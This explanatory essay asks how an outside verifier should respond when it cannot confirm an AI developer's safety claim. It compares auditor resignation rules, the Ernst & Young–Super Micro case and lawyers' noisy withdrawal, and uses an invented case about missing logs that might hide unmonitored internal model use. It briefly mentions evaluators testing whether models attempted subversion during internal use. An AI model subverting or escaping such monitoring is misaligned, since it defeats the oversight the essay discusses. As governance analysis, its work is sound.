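# When a verifier cannot confirm an AI developer's safety claim: resignation, noisy withdrawal and public dissent

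## What a verifier is asked to confirm, and the ways it can refuse

Companies that build advanced AI models make claims about safety, for example that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, or that staff use a new model only while other software watches it for misbehaviour. Outsiders can seldom check these claims because the evidence is on the companies' own servers. In the last few years, some companies have begun to let independent organisations examine part of that evidence. No one has settled what such an organisation should do when it cannot confirm a claim, and the most detailed answers come from older professions, chiefly company auditing and law.

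Some terms first. The company that builds the model and makes the claim is the *developer*. The outside person or organisation that checks the claim is the *verifier*. An *attestation* is a signed statement in which the verifier reports that the evidence it saw supports a specified claim, or does not support it. (OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also uses the word for something else. In its terms with the evaluator Apollo Research, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a "formal attestation" comes from OpenAI itself and backs up what its employees have told the evaluator.)

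An attestation addresses one claim, unlike much outside testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three kinds of outside work: confirming the developer's conclusions, running new tests with the outsider's own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Attestation is the first kind. The verifier may re-run the developer's tests, judge whether those tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, or check the whole argument from test results to a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

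The developer usually requests verification, but other people rely on the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the best available, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. They doubt that publishing everything would serve these readers, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Instead, they propose a verifier who sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion. Readers then have only the conclusion to go on, so its exact wording matters a great deal.

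### The four forms of an audit opinion

Auditors of company accounts report their conclusions in a few standard forms. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Under its *AS 3101*, an auditor may give an unqualified, or "clean", opinion after conducting the audit by the board's standards and concluding that the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". Anything else is a *modified opinion*. The international standard *ISA 705 Revised* and PCAOB's *AS 3105* define the same three types: qualified, adverse and disclaimer.

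The forms apply fairly well to AI. For example, a developer might claim that it ran all twelve of its biological-weapons tests on the version of the model it released.

| Form | What an auditor states about a company's accounts | What a verifier might state about the AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | They are fair in all material respects. | The developer ran all twelve tests on the released version. |
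| Qualified | They are fair except for the effects of a stated matter. | The claim holds, except that the developer ran one test on an earlier version. |
| Adverse | They are not fair. | The developer ran most of the tests on an earlier version, and the claim is wrong. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor expresses no opinion. | The developer kept no record of which version it tested, and the verifier can reach no conclusion. |

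An auditor who gives a qualified opinion must set out all the substantive reasons directly after it and must use the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is too weak. Whether an error in the accounts calls for a qualified or an adverse opinion depends on how large it is and how widely it affects the figures.

Different rules cover a *scope limitation*, where the verifier did not get evidence it needed, either because of the client or because of circumstances such as bad timing or poor records. The auditor then chooses between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer based on how much the missing check mattered to the opinion as a whole. If the client itself imposed a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer. This stricter rule makes sense because a client that chooses which evidence to withhold may well withhold the evidence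 that would hurt it.

Three refinements matter for AI. First, an auditor who can get sufficient evidence another way has no significant scope limitation to report. PCAOB's *AI 23*, an official interpretation of the standard ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation"), applies this to auditors who could not watch a stock count but could check the stock by other means. Second, the exception in a qualified opinion must refer to what the missing evidence might have shown. "Except for the limitation on our work" is unacceptable because it describes the auditor's work and not the accounts. Third, AS 3105 distinguishes evidence that someone has withheld or discarded from evidence that cannot exist yet. Nobody has records of how a model will behave next year, so their absence is ordinary uncertainty, but missing records of how it behaved last month may be a scope limitation.

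The analogy is imperfect. An auditor measures accounts against generally accepted accounting principles, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that AI developers have no comparable technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. It also concedes that this makes results from different assessors hard to compare. A verifier of AI claims therefore relies heavily on the developer's own wording, so a clean attestation of a vague claim can mean very little.

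### Three ways to end without a clean attestation

The forms of audit opinion differ in what the auditor writes. For AI testing, it helps to sort cases by what has gone wrong, because a verifier can fail to give a clean attestation for three different reasons.

The verifier may find evidence that contradicts the claim. For example, the developer may have run the tests on an older model, or a safeguard may not block what the developer promised it would. In auditing, this calls for an adverse opinion, or a qualified one if the fault is small and contained.

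The evidence may be missing. The verifier then has a scope limitation but knows of no falsehood, so it can honestly conclude only that it could not tell whether the claim is true.

The verifier may also have reached a conclusion, favourable or not, that it is not allowed to publish. The audit forms don't cover this case. They are written for reports that will reach their readers, and the model reports in AS 3105 are addressed to the shareholders and the board. A verifier's report may not reach its readers if the verifier works under a *nondisclosure agreement*, a contract that forbids it to reveal the developer's confidential information without consent.

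A verifier can lack both the evidence to confirm a claim and the right to publish its conclusions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was still part of the Alignment Research Center when it did some of the earliest outside work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later objected when people described this work as an audit. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access that a proper evaluation would have needed. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (adjust it by further training) and never had the final version.

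More recent work has been published, but under some developer control. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that it had worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI allowed publication, so this is not a case of suppression, but readers have no independent way to know what an unapproved version would have contained.

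### How outside testing of frontier AI works in 2026

Verifiers accept such terms because their field is small and developers take part voluntarily. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law obliges a developer to submit to outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act recommends it without requiring it. That month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Governments also do some testing by agreement with developers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the centre, which is part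 of the US government, signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release.

A private verifier's role depends on its contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe these as "bespoke contracts" whose terms the public rarely sees, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

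SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research*, developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model usage. METR has disclosed that depending on this access gives it an incentive to keep relations with developers cordial.

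The newest arrangement is the *embedded evaluator*, a verifier that works inside the developer for a period with some of the access an employee has. Anthropic has gone furthest with this arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described six METR staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

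OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers who read the terms thought they fell well short. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. An auditor would call this a scope limitation that the parties agreed before the work began. OpenAI responded, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects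 to deepen the relationships.

All of these arrangements involve confidentiality. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, after seeing one existing contract, that some let a developer block publication of its confidential information. Evaluators still publish a good deal, and some tell readers what the developer has cut.

### The missing-logs case

This section uses an invented case to compare the answers a verifier can give. A developer's staff already use its new model for programming and research. A monitoring system, software that reviews what the model does and flags suspicious behaviour, is supposed to cover all of that use. The developer asks a verifier to confirm this claim: "No internal use of our newest model ran outside our monitoring system last quarter."

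The verifier compares two sets of records. The usage logs list every session that anyone at the company ran with the model, and the monitoring records list every session that the monitoring system reviewed. Any session that appears only in the usage logs ran unmonitored. For 92% of the quarter, the two sets match. For the other 8%, about a week, the usage logs are missing from what the developer handed over. The verifier asks for them, but the developer declines, and no other record supplies the missing information.

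The case is invented, but the claim resembles ones that verifiers now examine. The statements Apollo has agreed to test at OpenAI include one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that one of METR's two assessments there concerns monitoring.

The 8% gap matters because the claim is that staff *never* bypassed the monitoring, and a single unmonitored session in the missing week would make it false. If a disk failure had wiped out a week at random, the other twelve weeks would still be decent evidence of how often staff bypass the monitoring, but these logs are not missing by chance. The developer may have an innocent reason for withholding them, such as an unannounced product that shows up in them. The verifier cannot tell an innocent reason from a guilty one, and it knows of no actual breach. Even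 complete logs would have left some doubt, since both sets of records come from the developer. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose for grading audits, a verifier could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they do not think is feasible yet.

Here the evidence is incomplete because of a restriction the client imposed. An auditor following AS 3105 would ordinarily disclaim an opinion. A verifier might instead offer a qualified attestation that covers the 92% and explicitly excludes any unmonitored use that the missing logs might have shown. Either document would be accurate. But the verifier has signed a nondisclosure agreement, no law compels the developer to publish what the verifier writes, and the developer would prefer a clean attestation or none at all.

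The verifier can respond in four ways. It can resign publicly and say that the developer withheld logs it needed. It can withdraw and tell a regulator that it has done so, or that it no longer stands behind its earlier work, without revealing the confidential facts. It can object privately, first to the developer's managers and then to its board. Or it can stay in the engagement and publish a dissent stating that it could not confirm the claim for 8% of the quarter.

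## Public resignation with reasons: the rule for company auditors

A verifier that resigns publicly gives up its access but can explain why it left. US rules require a listed company to announce its auditor's departure by a set deadline and to describe any dispute that preceded it. The auditor can then contradict the company's account in the same public file. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, receives and publishes both statements.

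A modified opinion on a listed company's annual accounts is nearly useless to the client, which helps explain why an auditor might resign instead of giving one. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts that carry a disclaimer, an adverse opinion or an "except for" qualification do not meet the filing requirements. If the auditor qualifies its opinion because it could not do all the necessary work, SEC staff conclude that the required audit has not taken place. The company then counts as having filed late and can lose the use of simplified forms for selling new shares. Staff accept a qualified report only in rare cases, and the company needs a waiver first.

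So the company has to satisfy its auditor or find another one, and an auditor it cannot satisfy has little reason to stay. The SEC is more tolerant about internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records reliable. A company can still file if its auditor finds a serious weakness in these controls and gives an adverse opinion on them.

### What the company must announce

Listed companies report a change of auditor under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for important events that cannot wait for the next quarterly report. Under the instructions to the SEC's *Form 8-K*, the company has four business days from the event to file. If the event falls on a weekend or holiday, the count starts on the next business day. Hiring a replacement is a separate event, but Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm guide, notes that one filing can cover both if they happen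 close together.

Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general list of disclosure requirements, determines what goes into the announcement. The company must say whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed. Cooley advises companies to use exactly these terms, since a phrase such as "the parties agreed to end the relationship" doesn't make clear who ended it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must also disclose whether its board or audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) recommended or approved the change, and whether the auditor modified any of its reports in the past two years.

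The company must then describe any *disagreements* with the auditor over accounting principles, what the accounts disclose, or the scope and procedure of the audit. A disagreement counts if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the company not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction, so the company must disclose even a dispute in which it gave way. A difference of opinion is enough, even if the two sides never argued. The rule exempts only initial differences that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared once the auditor had the rest.

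It must also describe *reportable events*, which can occur even when management and the auditor agree completely. Item 304 lists four kinds, and each depends on something the auditor has told the company:

- The company lacks the internal controls it needs to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor can no longer rely on what management tells it, or is unwilling to be associated with the accounts.
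- The auditor needs to widen the audit significantly, or has information that might undermine the accounts if it investigated further, and has not done that work, for example because it left.
- The auditor has concluded that information it holds materially undermines the accounts, and the company has not resolved the problem.

SEC staff also count an adverse opinion on internal controls as a reportable event. The disclosure covers the last two fiscal years and the time since, up to the auditor's departure, so a company cannot avoid it by waiting for a new fiscal year before parting with a difficult auditor.

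The company must also state whether it has authorised the departing auditor to answer the new one's questions fully, and must describe any limit it has set and the reason. If, before hiring the new auditor, it consulted that firm about a disputed matter or about what opinion it might give, the company may have to disclose this too. These disclosures make it harder for a company to go "opinion shopping", or look for an auditor who will approve what the last one would not.

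### The auditor's reply

The company must send the departing auditor a copy of its announcement no later than the day it files it with the SEC. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the announcement and, if not, where the auditor disagrees. The company then files this letter as an exhibit to its Form 8-K, so anyone who looks up the announcement can also find the auditor's response.

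If the auditor's letter isn't ready in time, the company has to file it by amendment within ten business days of the first filing, as *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings* explains. It also has to file the letter within two business days of receiving it. An auditor may decline to write one, but under SEC staff guidance the company should then disclose the refusal.

The letter gives a company good reason to describe an auditor's departure accurately the first time. The company would prefer to attribute the departure to fees or a routine change of firm, but it knows that the auditor will read its account within days and that it will have to publish any correction itself.

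A professional rule formerly also required departing auditors to write to both the company and the SEC's chief accountant, as the SEC's inspector general described in *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* (Stachnik, 2003). The SEC could therefore learn of a departure even if the company filed nothing.

The auditor replies to a text that the company drafted, and can limit its reply to the paragraphs it knows about. It might agree that it resigned on a certain date but offer no view on the company's explanation. Investors would then learn little more than that the auditor did not endorse the explanation.

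### Why the rule would help an AI verifier

In the missing-logs case, the developer refused to hand over a week of usage records. Under Item 304, this would count as a disagreement about scope. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the developer would have four business days to announce that the verifier had resigned after a disagreement over access to those records. The developer could add its own explanation, for example that the logs would have exposed an unannounced product. The verifier would then confirm or correct the developer's account.

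This exchange would keep the contents of the logs secret, but outsiders would learn that nobody had confirmed the monitoring claim, and why. It would also avoid most of the conflict with the verifier's nondisclosure agreement, because the law would require the developer to make the main disclosure about its own affairs, and the verifier would comment on a text that was already public.

Another advantage of the rule is that it applies to every departure. Auditors leave clients for many ordinary reasons, and the company files the same form each time. An AI verifier that published its reasons voluntarily would stand out for embarrassing a client, and other developers might avoid it. Under a compulsory rule, it would only be answering questions that every departing verifier had to answer. Departures without a dispute would also become informative, because the verifier could contradict a developer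 that reported no disagreements.

The largest benefit may come before anyone resigns, because a manager who refuses an auditor's request knows that the refusal could appear in a public filing within a week. A similar rule for AI would shift some bargaining power from developers to verifiers. In the missing-logs case, the developer might prefer handing over the records with the product's name blacked out to having its refusal made public.

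A critic could object that resignation removes the outsider who knows the most, and who can then no longer check whether monitoring improved in the next quarter. The rule also takes effect only when someone leaves, so a verifier that needs the client's goodwill can stay, accept a narrower claim and never trigger disclosure. Auditing rules partly address the first problem by requiring the company to find a successor, and partly address the second by requiring it to disclose old disagreements when an auditor eventually leaves. A later section covers how much investors learn from resignations in practice.

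### Illegal acts and the one-day deadlines

An auditor who discovers a crime has a different route to the SEC that doesn't require resigning. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (*Audit requirements* in the U.S. Code) sets out the steps.

1. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act determines whether one has probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, or the whole board if there is no such committee.
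2. The auditor then asks whether the act has a material effect on the accounts, whether management and the board have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and whether this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or a resignation. If the answer is yes each time, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board as soon as practicable.
3. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the SEC. It must give the auditor a copy of the notice within the same period.
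4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must either resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day.
5. An auditor who chooses to resign must still send the SEC its report by that deadline.

A board that receives the report on a Monday therefore has until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by Wednesday, even if it resigns. Section 10A protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the conclusions in that report.

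Unlike an Item 4.01 filing, these reports are not public. Under SEC (2011) regulations, the auditor sends its report to the Office of the Chief Accountant, and the SEC treats it as confidential, much like its own investigative records. The report does not replace the public letter under Item 304, so an auditor who resigns over an illegal act may have to give the regulator the details and the public a shorter account.

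Auditors seldom reach the end of this process. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, an automated summary of a 2025 SEC notice, describes the reports as rare and gives the SEC's estimate of the total added burden as five hours a year. Reports may be rare because the threat of one makes boards act at the second step, which would be a success, or because auditors avoid concluding that the conditions hold.

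Section 10A would not help with the missing logs, because the verifier has found no illegal act, and it is not obviously illegal for a developer to refuse records to a verifier that no law required it to hire. Nor would it help with many other AI safety claims, which can be false without anyone having broken a law.

### The British version: the auditor writes first

In Britain the auditor gives the first account of its departure, whereas in the United States the company does and the auditor comments on it. Under sections 519 to 525 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor of a "public interest company" must write a statement of its reasons whenever it leaves. Public interest companies are banks, insurers and companies with securities on a UK regulated market. Auditors of other companies can sometimes leave without a statement, for example when a private company's auditor steps down at the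 end of its normal term, or when the company no longer needs an audit and nothing about the departure needs to be brought to the attention of shareholders or creditors.

If the auditor of a public interest company resigns partway through its term, the procedure runs as follows.

| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Send the statement of reasons to the company | With the notice of resignation |
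| Auditor | Send a copy to the audit regulator | At the same time |
| Company | Send copies to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, or ask a court to stop this | 14 days after receiving the statement |
| Auditor | Send a copy to the registrar of companies, whose files the public can read | Within seven days after a 21-day wait, unless the company has gone to court |
| Company | Tell the audit regulator what it believes the reasons were, or endorse the auditor's statement | 28 days after the auditor leaves |

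The regulator for these companies is the Financial Reporting Council. For other companies, the professional bodies that supervise auditors receive the copy, according to the accountancy body ACCA's *Auditors’ cessation/resignation statement*. Either may pass it to the government. Auditors and company officers who ignore these duties commit an offence and can be fined, although they have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to comply.

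The court procedure addresses the risk that a departing auditor will use its statement to retaliate against the company, a risk that would probably worry AI developers too. A company can stop the statement from circulating if it convinces the court that the auditor is seeking "needless publicity for defamatory matter". The court may then also order the auditor to pay some or all of the company's costs. The company must still tell everyone who would have received the statement what the court decided. It cannot keep the reasons from the regulator, because the auditor sent the regulator a copy at the outset.

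The British rule gives the auditor more control over the wording but also makes it easier to be vague. The act requires "the reasons" and any matters that shareholders or creditors should know about, but has no equivalent of Item 304's detailed categories. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, has published advice on writing more informative resignation statements, which implies that many were not informative enough. For AI verifiers, combining the two models looks better than using either alone. The verifier would write its own statement, as in Britain, but would have to answer fixed questions about refused evidence and unresolved disagreements, as in the United States.

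### Ernst & Young leaves Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a California company, makes servers for data centres, including those that run AI. In March 2023 it hired Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's largest accounting firms, to audit its accounts for the year ending in June 2024. In 2020 the company had paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation into its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, as Capital Brief reported.

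EY raised concerns in July 2024 about transparency, internal controls and other matters, and Super Micro's board set up a special committee to investigate. The committee reported interim findings to EY on 2 October. EY resigned on 24 October, partway through the audit and, as TheFly reported, without having issued any reports on the company. Super Micro filed its Form 8-K on 30 October, four business days after the resignation.

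The filing quoted EY's resignation letter, in which EY wrote that new information had left it unable "to rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". This closely follows the wording of one of Item 304's reportable events, but the rule mentions only management's representations, and EY added the audit committee's. An auditor in dispute with management normally takes the matter to the audit committee, so EY was telling readers that it no longer trusted the committee either.

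According to the Associated Press' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, the filing also disclosed that EY had questioned whether the company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values" and whether its directors could oversee the business independently of the chief executive. EY did not explain what the new information was or claim that any particular figure was wrong.

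Super Micro said in the same filing that it disagreed with EY's decision and did not expect to restate its results for fiscal 2024 or earlier years. It also authorised EY to answer its successor's questions. Longport reported that EY, in its letter to the SEC, agreed with only parts of the company's account. Super Micro's shares fell by a third in a day. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* noted that the company also had to amend the terms of a loan.

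Super Micro needed a new auditor because it was already late with its annual report, and the Nasdaq stock exchange could remove its shares from trading. On 18 November it announced that it had hired BDO, another large firm, and Fortune (2024) reported that it gave Nasdaq a plan for returning to compliance.

The special committee finished its work on 2 December. According to *Super Micro exonerated by internal review, no financial restatements*, its lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on the review and its forensic accountants 2,500. They drew on more than 9 million documents and interviewed 68 people. The committee found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. It also concluded that the facts it examined did not support EY's resignation or the conclusions in EY's letter, as TipRanks reported from the company's announcement. The shares rose by more than 20% that morning, according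 to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*.

The same review did find lapses. Super Micro had rehired people who resigned after an internal investigation in 2017 and had not promptly told EY or the audit committee, CFO Dive reported. It had also made a consulting arrangement in June 2024 without telling EY first. The committee recommended that the company appoint a new chief financial officer and chief compliance officer, according to Fortune.

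BDO completed the audit in February 2025. It gave a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls.

Each side could claim some support from this. BDO's clean opinion favours Super Micro, which had insisted that its figures were sound, while its adverse opinion on controls favours EY, which had raised the subject in July. The special committee's verdict on EY deserves less weight than BDO's findings, because Super Micro's board had appointed the committee to examine, among others, the board itself. The committee's list of things that nobody had told EY is also relevant to EY's complaint that it could not rely on what the company told it.

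EY's statement was about trust, but many readers took it as a statement about the accounts. An investor who sold in October believing the figures were false was probably wrong. The resignation did show that a competent auditor could not confirm the figures, but it gave investors no way to tell how serious the underlying problem was. The verifier with missing logs would face the same difficulty. A truthful public resignation over 8% of the records could easily lead people to believe that staff had bypassed the monitoring, when the verifier does not know whether they had.

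### What the rule takes for granted

Super Micro had to explain EY's departure because its shares traded publicly. Some AI developers, including Meta and Google's parent company, are also publicly traded, but Item 4.01 covers only the firm that audits a company's accounts. If an evaluator such as METR stopped work at Google in protest, the rule would not require Google to announce it.

The consequences for Super Micro also depended on the law requiring an audit. Without that requirement, the company could have lost EY, received some bad press and carried on without an auditor. An AI developer can do the equivalent today because outside evaluation is voluntary. The SEC's role matters too, because it receives the documents and can punish a company that files a false account or none. A later section covers whether any AI law gives a regulator a similar role.

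BDO could replace EY as Super Micro's auditor because several firms are large enough to audit a company like that, and because Super Micro let EY talk to BDO. Most AI evaluators are small, and a developer's nondisclosure agreement may stop a departing verifier from telling the next one what evidence it could not get. If the second verifier doesn't know which logs the first one asked for, the developer can ask it to verify a narrower claim that doesn't depend on them.

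A developer and a verifier could write part of the rule into their contract. The developer would promise to announce the end of the engagement within four business days and to publish the verifier's reply with the announcement. This would reproduce the two-sided exchange and give the verifier the developer's advance consent to speak. But if the developer broke its promise, the verifier would have to sue a much richer company to enforce it.

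Even a well-drafted contract would do little for short engagements. Resignation means something when an auditor gives up a continuing appointment early, as EY did. A verifier with only a few days of access, like SecureBio with OpenAI's Astra model, may not learn that it lacks the evidence it needs until its access ends, and by then it has no position to resign from. Embedded evaluators stay longer, so their situation is much closer to an auditor's.

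## Withdrawal with notice to the regulator: the SEC's proposal for lawyers

When an auditor resigns from a listed company, the law makes the company publish the auditor's explanation. No such rule exists for lawyers, who owe their clients secrecy and often cannot tell the victims of a client's fraud what the client did. Noisy withdrawal is the legal profession's partial solution. The lawyer stops working for the client, tells outsiders that professional duty was the reason, and disowns any earlier document that the client could still use to deceive people, but does not describe the fraud.

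The argument for this method is that it lets a lawyer warn outsiders without revealing the facts behind the warning. Outsiders learn that someone who saw the evidence gave up a paying client over it. That is reason enough to question the client, and a regulator can demand answers. The lawyer keeps the client's confidences, and the client loses only the benefit of the lawyer's reputation, which it had no right to use for a fraud. Someone who has signed a nondisclosure agreement, as AI verifiers usually have, could warn outsiders in much the same way.

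### A compromise in the lawyers' ethics code

In the early 1980s, a commission of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, drafted model ethics rules for the states to adopt. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), the commission wanted to let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent a fraud that would do substantial financial harm, or to repair the damage if the client had used the lawyer's services to commit it. The ABA's House of Delegates, which votes on its policies, rejected this proposal.

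According to *Rule 1.6 and the Noisy Withdrawal*, the delegates settled on a weaker compromise when they adopted the rules in August 1983. It was a comment attached to Rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule. If a client will use a lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud, the lawyer must withdraw and continue to keep the client's confidences. Still, the rule does not stop the lawyer from announcing the withdrawal or disowning an earlier opinion or document.

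The ABA's ethics committee explained what this meant in Formal Opinion 92-366. In the case before it, a lawyer had written an opinion letter (a formal statement of legal conclusions for others to rely on) based on false evidence from the clients, who then used the letter to obtain a loan. The committee reasoned that a client who keeps using such a letter is in effect still using the lawyer's services, even if the lawyer refuses all new work. The lawyer may therefore have to repudiate the letter to stop helping with the fraud.

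The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Noisy Withdrawals Urban Bankruptcy Legend or Invaluable Ethical Tool* explains that the committee let a lawyer disown work only if the client was continuing the fraud or intended a new one. If the fraud was over, the lawyer had to stay quiet. A strong dissent would have barred the lawyer from disowning any work, even on the facts of the case.

Readers have disagreed about whether the opinion creates a duty. The institute's article treats disavowal as optional, and the committee did write "may disavow". The consumer group Public Citizen (2003) pointed to the committee's reasoning, under which silence could amount to assisting the fraud. The text supports both readings. Ten years after the opinion, the SEC tried to settle the matter by making disavowal compulsory.

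The committee's reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. Suppose a verifier gave a developer a clean attestation last quarter and now has reason to think it was wrong. If the developer still displays the attestation on its website, the verifier's name still reassures people, even if the verifier has stopped work.

### OPM Leasing and the lawyers who left quietly

OPM Leasing Services leased computers to businesses and defrauded its lenders through the 1970s and into the early 1980s. According to the SEC, the fraud was exposed after a lawyer noticed that one of OPM's largest customers was paying OPM, although the lease agreement required it to pay the lender that had financed the computers. Months of inquiry turned up no paperwork for two of the leases, and the lender's copies showed that OPM had fabricated them. The customer's real payments were fairly small, so OPM had routed them through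 its own accounts and added its own money to pay the lender the inflated sums in the forged leases.

OPM's law firm finally withdrew after a lawyer for OPM's head of accounting warned the firm that the company "could not survive without continuing wrongdoing". But the firm agreed to call its departure a "mutual determination". As the firm expected, OPM hired another firm and gave its in-house lawyers more work.

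The new firm and the new chief legal officer each wanted to know why the old firm had left. OPM told them it had agreed not to discuss the reasons. It let them believe that the agreement protected the old firm, which had supposedly charged exorbitant fees and been too small to handle the uneven flow of work. Over the following months, the new lawyers unknowingly handled more than $15 million in fraudulent transactions.

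The old firm's silence let OPM invent an explanation, and the agreement not to discuss the matter made that explanation more believable. The new lawyers had asked the right question, so even a short, honest notice from their predecessors would probably have made them cautious. An AI developer could likewise use a nondisclosure agreement to keep its verifier silent, then tell the next one that the first was slow or expensive.

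### The 2002 proposal

After the collapse of the energy company Enron and other corporate scandals, Congress ordered the SEC, in Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent companies before the agency. The standards had to include an up-the-ladder rule. Under this rule, a lawyer with evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive and then, if they do not respond appropriately, to the board or one of its committees.

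The SEC published its proposal in November 2002. It contained the up-the-ladder rule, but it also covered what a lawyer should do if the board failed to act. Under section 205.3(d), an outside lawyer would have to make a noisy withdrawal if four conditions held together:

- The lawyer had reported evidence of a material violation inside the company.
- The company had not responded appropriately within a reasonable time.
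- The lawyer reasonably believed that the violation was continuing or about to happen.
- The violation was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

A response was appropriate if it gave the lawyer reasonable grounds to believe that there was no violation or that the company had dealt with it. For example, the company might provide an opinion from a reputable second law firm that answered the lawyer's concerns. A bare assurance that nothing was wrong would not be enough.

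Once the conditions held, the outside lawyer had to do three things:

1. Withdraw at once from all work for the company, and tell it that the withdrawal was based on "professional considerations".
2. Send the SEC written notice of the withdrawal within one business day, using the same phrase.
3. Promptly disown, to the SEC, anything in a company filing that the lawyer had helped prepare and reasonably believed was or might be materially false or misleading.

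The proposal let in-house lawyers keep their jobs, because the SEC considered it "unreasonably harsh" to make them resign. They had one business day to tell the SEC that they intended to disown part of a filing, and then had to disown it promptly in writing. An in-house lawyer who had not worked on any misleading filing did not have to notify the SEC, so the SEC could learn nothing from an in-house lawyer's silence.

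If the violation was over and had no continuing effect, both kinds of lawyer were allowed, but not required, to take these steps. The SEC defined continuing violations broadly, so an uncorrected error in an old filing counted as continuing for as long as investors might rely on it.

Two further provisions dealt with companies that might try to suppress a lawyer's warning. The first, which came from the OPM case, would have required the chief legal officer to tell any replacement that the previous lawyer had left because of professional considerations. The second responded to a vote by the governors of the Florida Bar in August 2002. A Florida lawyer believed that his employer, a large corporation, had inflated its profits by several million dollars. He told its top executives and lost his job. The governors decided by 22 votes to 15 that he could not report his concerns to the SEC. The second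 provision would have allowed a lawyer who reasonably believed that a company had fired them for reporting a violation to tell the SEC so and disown filings.

A company could also relieve its lawyers of the decision by setting up a committee of independent directors to investigate their reports. A lawyer who reported to this committee would have had no further duties. If the company then ignored the committee's instructions, each committee member, the chief legal officer and the chief executive would have been responsible for notifying the SEC of the violation itself, which is more than an outside lawyer would have had to disclose.

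### Whether the notice reveals a confidence

The proposed rule stated that the notice "does not breach the attorney-client privilege", which keeps communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. The SEC reasoned that the notice would contain no such communications, and that the phrase "professional considerations" would keep the facts confidential while making clear that the dispute went well beyond legal strategy or fees. It added that nearly forty states already allowed lawyers to reveal far more to prevent a client's fraud. It also argued that a lawyer who sent the notice would not be acting as the company's agent, so the company would not lose its privilege in later lawsuits.

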